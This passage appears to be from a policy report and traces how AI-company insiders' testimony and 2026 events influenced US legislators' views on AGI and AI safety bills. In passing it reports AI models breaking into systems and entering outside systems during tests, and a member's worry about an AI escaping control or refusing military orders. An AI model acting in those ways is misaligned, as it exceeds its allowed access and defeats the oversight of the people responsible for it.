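Warner's emphasis has changed more than most legislators'. When LeCun testified to the Intelligence Committee in September 2023, Warner opened by talking about realistic fakes from foreign governments. Three years later he wanted AI systems to "remain under human control" and said the companies building them were "warning us that the technology is advancing faster than our safeguards". *Warner Warns AI Risks ‘No Longer Theoretical’* (Gatz, 2026) reports that Warner had just joined Schatz and Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey in introducing a bill that would give a federal safety board access to the most advanced models at least 45 days before release.

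Sen. Mark Warner, a senior member of the Intelligence Committee, gave insiders' warnings as his reason to act, but he was referring to warnings that companies made in public in 2026. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) introduced an interview with him by describing researchers who had resigned over safety and industry leaders who wanted stronger oversight.

Before the former employees testified, Warner had also wanted the government to have early access to models. In a July 2024 letter, he and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would allow this, and also asked about the company's non-disparagement agreements. Warner seems to have encountered the insiders' open letter and the press coverage of OpenAI's contracts before any testimony. He has risked little by acting, since a Democrat loses little by disagreeing with Trump.

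### The House committee on China

Krishnamoorthi announced his AGI Safety Act in his opening statement, before Clark or Beall spoke. He may have seen their written testimony, but he probably had the idea for the bill earlier. His own material was a film clip and a press report that OpenAI's chief scientist had said he wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Insiders may therefore have influenced Krishnamoorthi without testifying.

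The testimony's effect on Moran is harder to judge. According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, he began by saying that American innovators could win the race "if we will just get out of the way". By the end of his five minutes he had agreed with Beall that an AI system able to build its own successors would cross a critical red line. Thirteen months later he and Lieu introduced a bill that would let the government shut an AI system down. The bill was a considerable shift for a Republican who had wanted government out of the way, and it put him at odds with an administration that opposed heavy restrictions.

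But he came to the hearing already understanding that AI systems would soon do their own research and development, sometimes in ways that people cannot control, and he asked how the United States could best use this. The bill also has no provision aimed at the red line, and a system could build its successor without causing any of the incidents that would let the government step in.

Events in 2026 fit the timing better. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the bill to the break-in by OpenAI's models that July. The sponsors had probably drafted most of it before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the government's June order against Anthropic's models could have prompted it. Beall's organization endorsed the bill, so at least one witness from 2025 was still involved.

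Tokuda gave a witness the most explicit credit, telling Beall that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a collection of politicians' remarks on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, omits the words about Beall from her sentence, so it looks like her own conclusion. The full sentence is better evidence that the testimony influenced her, though weaker evidence of what she believes.

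Tokuda and Moran were both responding to Beall, who did not work for an AI developer. He had offered no date for AGI, so if he changed their minds, a forecast was not the reason.

Torres treated superintelligence as a real prospect and concluded that the country should race to build it first. He said so before asking Clark about it, so he was not reporting something he had just learned. Dusty Johnson did credit the testimony, which he suspected had frightened many of the members, but he too concluded that the country had to win. Counting only moves toward caution would miss this effect, because someone who comes to believe that AGI is close may well want to go faster.

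Moulton had warned about an AI arms race in a Boston Globe op-ed two years earlier. He cited Clark's date in arguing against the moratorium. The moratorium failed, but the objections from Hawley and his colleagues probably mattered more because Republicans controlled the Senate.

### Two hearings with the same share of questioners

At the September 2024 hearing, two of the seven senators who asked questions, Blumenthal and Blackburn, mentioned AGI. In June 2025, four of the fourteen representatives who asked questions (Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Torres and Tokuda) mentioned AGI or superintelligence. Both shares are 29%. Including Moran, who described AI that does its own research, would raise the second share to 36%.

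These numbers neither support nor refute the idea that members were suddenly becoming aware of AGI. With only seven senators, one more question about AGI would have raised the first share to 43%.

The two panels also had no members in common. One was a Senate subcommittee that had spent more than a year on AI and consumer protection, and it questioned former employees weeks before an election. The other was a House committee on China, whose members probably already saw technology as a race. DeepSeek's success came between the hearings, and the 2025 witnesses spoke more directly about superintelligence. Any of these differences could account for even a large gap between the two shares.

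It would be better to compare the same legislators before and after. Blumenthal's subcommittee had heard about short timelines in July 2023, when Blumenthal raised superhuman AI and Klobuchar said there weren't three years to spare. In 2024 Blumenthal raised the subject again, while Klobuchar concentrated on journalism and elections. That suggests no increase in interest, though two senators are too few to generalize from.

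The count also doesn't measure quality. Tokuda's question about an AI that escapes every country's control counts the same as Dunn's passing reference to "the AGI world". *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the June 2025 hearing, describes most of the talk as rhetoric that assumed winning was what mattered, but calls some of the questions excellent.

### What members and staff heard in private

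Members also had contact with insiders outside hearings. Altman had described an early version of his technology to Blumenthal in the senator's office. Dunn greeted Clark with "good to see you again" and quoted from his newsletter. Krishnamoorthi recalled an earlier meeting at which Clark described giving Claude his diary entries after the birth of his child and asking what he had left out. Krishnamoorthi recounted this as a demonstration of what AI could do and did not mention a timeline.

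Private meetings with members could easily have mattered more than testimony. They have no five-minute limit, and a member can admit confusion without an audience. They also make it hard to tell whether a hearing changed a member's mind, because the same witness may have made the same case in private weeks earlier.

The record contains little about congressional staff. Mitchell told senators in 2024 that she had met staff and been impressed by their intelligence. Clark offered to discuss energy with Moran privately in more detail. Fellowship programs such as TechCongress place people with technical training in congressional offices, and some fellows presumably brief members on AI. But a technical fellow's presence in an office doesn't show what the fellow thinks about AGI or whether the member listens.

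No public survey appears to have measured staff views on AGI before and after either hearing. The survey that scored members' public statements on AGI did not measure their aides' views. If the testimony mainly changed the views of the aides who write members' questions and draft their bills, the change may not be publicly visible.

### What members cited afterward

Clark's forecast reached another committee. On September 17, 2025, Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, testified before a House Oversight subcommittee. The official record, *Shaping Tomorrow* (House Oversight Committee, 2025), shows that he told members about Clark's testimony and repeated the firm version of the forecast, in which Clark expected transformative AI by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

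Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired the subcommittee, had opened by saying that some experts thought AGI or the "singularity" was only a few years away, while others thought it was decades away or impossible. Hammond later explained the singularity as the point at which AI can build its own successors. Mace asked him directly how soon it would come, which few members at the earlier hearings had done.

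But she quoted Elon Musk's date of 2026, not Clark's, and added that people in technology had told her a thousand or two thousand days, which would be mid-2028 or early 2031 counting from the hearing. Insiders were clearly shaping her expectations, though not mainly through testimony.

Hammond thought 2026 was "pretty aggressive" and leaned toward 2029. A few minutes later, Representative John McGuire of Virginia attributed a 2026 prediction to him, shortening a witness's timeline as Blumenthal had. When Hammond's fellow witness Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution raised the environmental impact of new data centers, McGuire said he personally would not care about that because he wanted to win.

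By 2026, members could point to what AI had already done. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reported that many members at a House Oversight roundtable on April 16 were worried by Anthropic's disclosure that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar worked, answered that he did not think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research. At the same roundtable, McGuire worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force.

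Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, opened a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing similarly on June 4. In Hendrix's (2026) transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, he describes models that find unknown software flaws, Chinese models that anyone can download, and AI that could help with "the hardest steps of building a biological weapon". The last is very close to what Amodei told senators in 2023, but Amodei had to forecast the danger, whereas Ogles could present it as one that existing safeguards were holding back.

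Ogles also said that his committee had taken these threats seriously "for months" and had held briefings and roundtables with the leading AI laboratories. That timing links the committee's concern more to the recent models than to the testimony of 2024 or 2025.

One of his witnesses, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, pointed out that the models' hacking ability was in line with forecasts from more than a year earlier. He said it should not have come as a surprise, and that anyone caught off guard should treat it as a wake-up call. His remark is some evidence that the forecasts had not changed how Congress and the agencies prepared.

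### Other explanations

The first wave of interest came more from ChatGPT than from any witness. ChatGPT led to Altman's Senate appearance in May 2023, and by the end of that year senators had heard every main argument that insiders later made, including that AI could cause human extinction. The 2025 hearings were about China because of DeepSeek. Krishnamoorthi's committee had investigated the company before Clark and Beall appeared, and Beall himself called DeepSeek "our Sputnik moment".

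Published scenarios are a plausible source for some of the questions in June 2025. "AI 2027," by Kokotajlo and others, had come out that April, and Moran asked about its central idea, AI taking over AI research, though he did not name a source. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut and former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg also published warnings about AI that month, according to Transformer, so a member could have picked up the subject from several places in the same few weeks.

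Lobbyists worked on both sides. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, planned to spend at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the moratorium. Tegmark had complained in 2023 that the industry's lobbyists used China to steer the debate. Clark and Beall were also representing their organizations' interests when they testified, so testimony and lobbying are hard to separate.

Legislators also respond to voters. Two weeks after the 2026 election, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and Senator Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader. He cited experts' warnings of a catastrophic incident in the short term and suggested considering a ban on AI that improves itself beyond human control. He also recommended a select committee on AI, partly because it would present Democrats as the party Americans trust on the subject (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).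 He may fully believe the warnings and still have raised them then because of the election.

The events of 2026 are the strongest rival explanation for the recent bills. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes a familiar pattern in which a company produces a frighteningly powerful model, officials scramble, states pass laws and Congress tries to set a federal standard. Senators Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons wrote a bill on military AI because of the Pentagon's public fight with Anthropic. Senators Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced similar bills after the same dispute.

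Insiders still matter, but they can now reach Congress without testifying. In September 2026, Rozen reported on a departing researcher named Coxon, whose allegations spread rapidly on social media. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, backed him and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Democrats then led calls for new rules, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. AI models had also entered outside systems during tests, so it is hard to tell how much the insiders prompted these calls.

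Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who is not a security specialist, relied on statements by company leaders when he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence that month. According to his office, he argued that they publicly acknowledged not fully understanding their own technology. On the same day, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as AGI, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a bill takes preparation, but it shows that people in 2026 had little need for forecasts from old hearings.

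### Members who stayed unconvinced

House Speaker Mike Johnson of Louisiana was the most powerful member to reject the warnings. In September 2026 he said that the industry's concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to. He also said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development.

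The former employees' testimony bears most directly on his second reason. Toner told senators in 2024 that people at several companies had said something like "please help us slow down", because they wanted outside rules to protect them from market pressure. Saunders said OpenAI set release dates before deciding how much safety testing would fit. Johnson could answer that people who want to slow down are free to resign, but their resignations would not slow the company. His third reason is stronger, because even someone who accepts the shortest timeline might fear that an American pause would hand the lead to China, which is roughly what Torres and Dusty Johnson believed.

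Turner Lee had a different reason for doubt. She had told the House Oversight subcommittee that she was far more skeptical of AGI and existential threats because too little is known about them, and that she wanted Congress to protect consumers first. Members who prefer to regulate fraud, bias and job losses can start without settling the argument about AGI.

Other Republicans agreed that there was a problem but did not think Congress should move first. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, disagreed with Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first, after which Congress could turn some of those rules into law. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote on any proposal soon, because time was short and the Senate had other priorities. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed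 AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch the day after Trump's post about guardrails.
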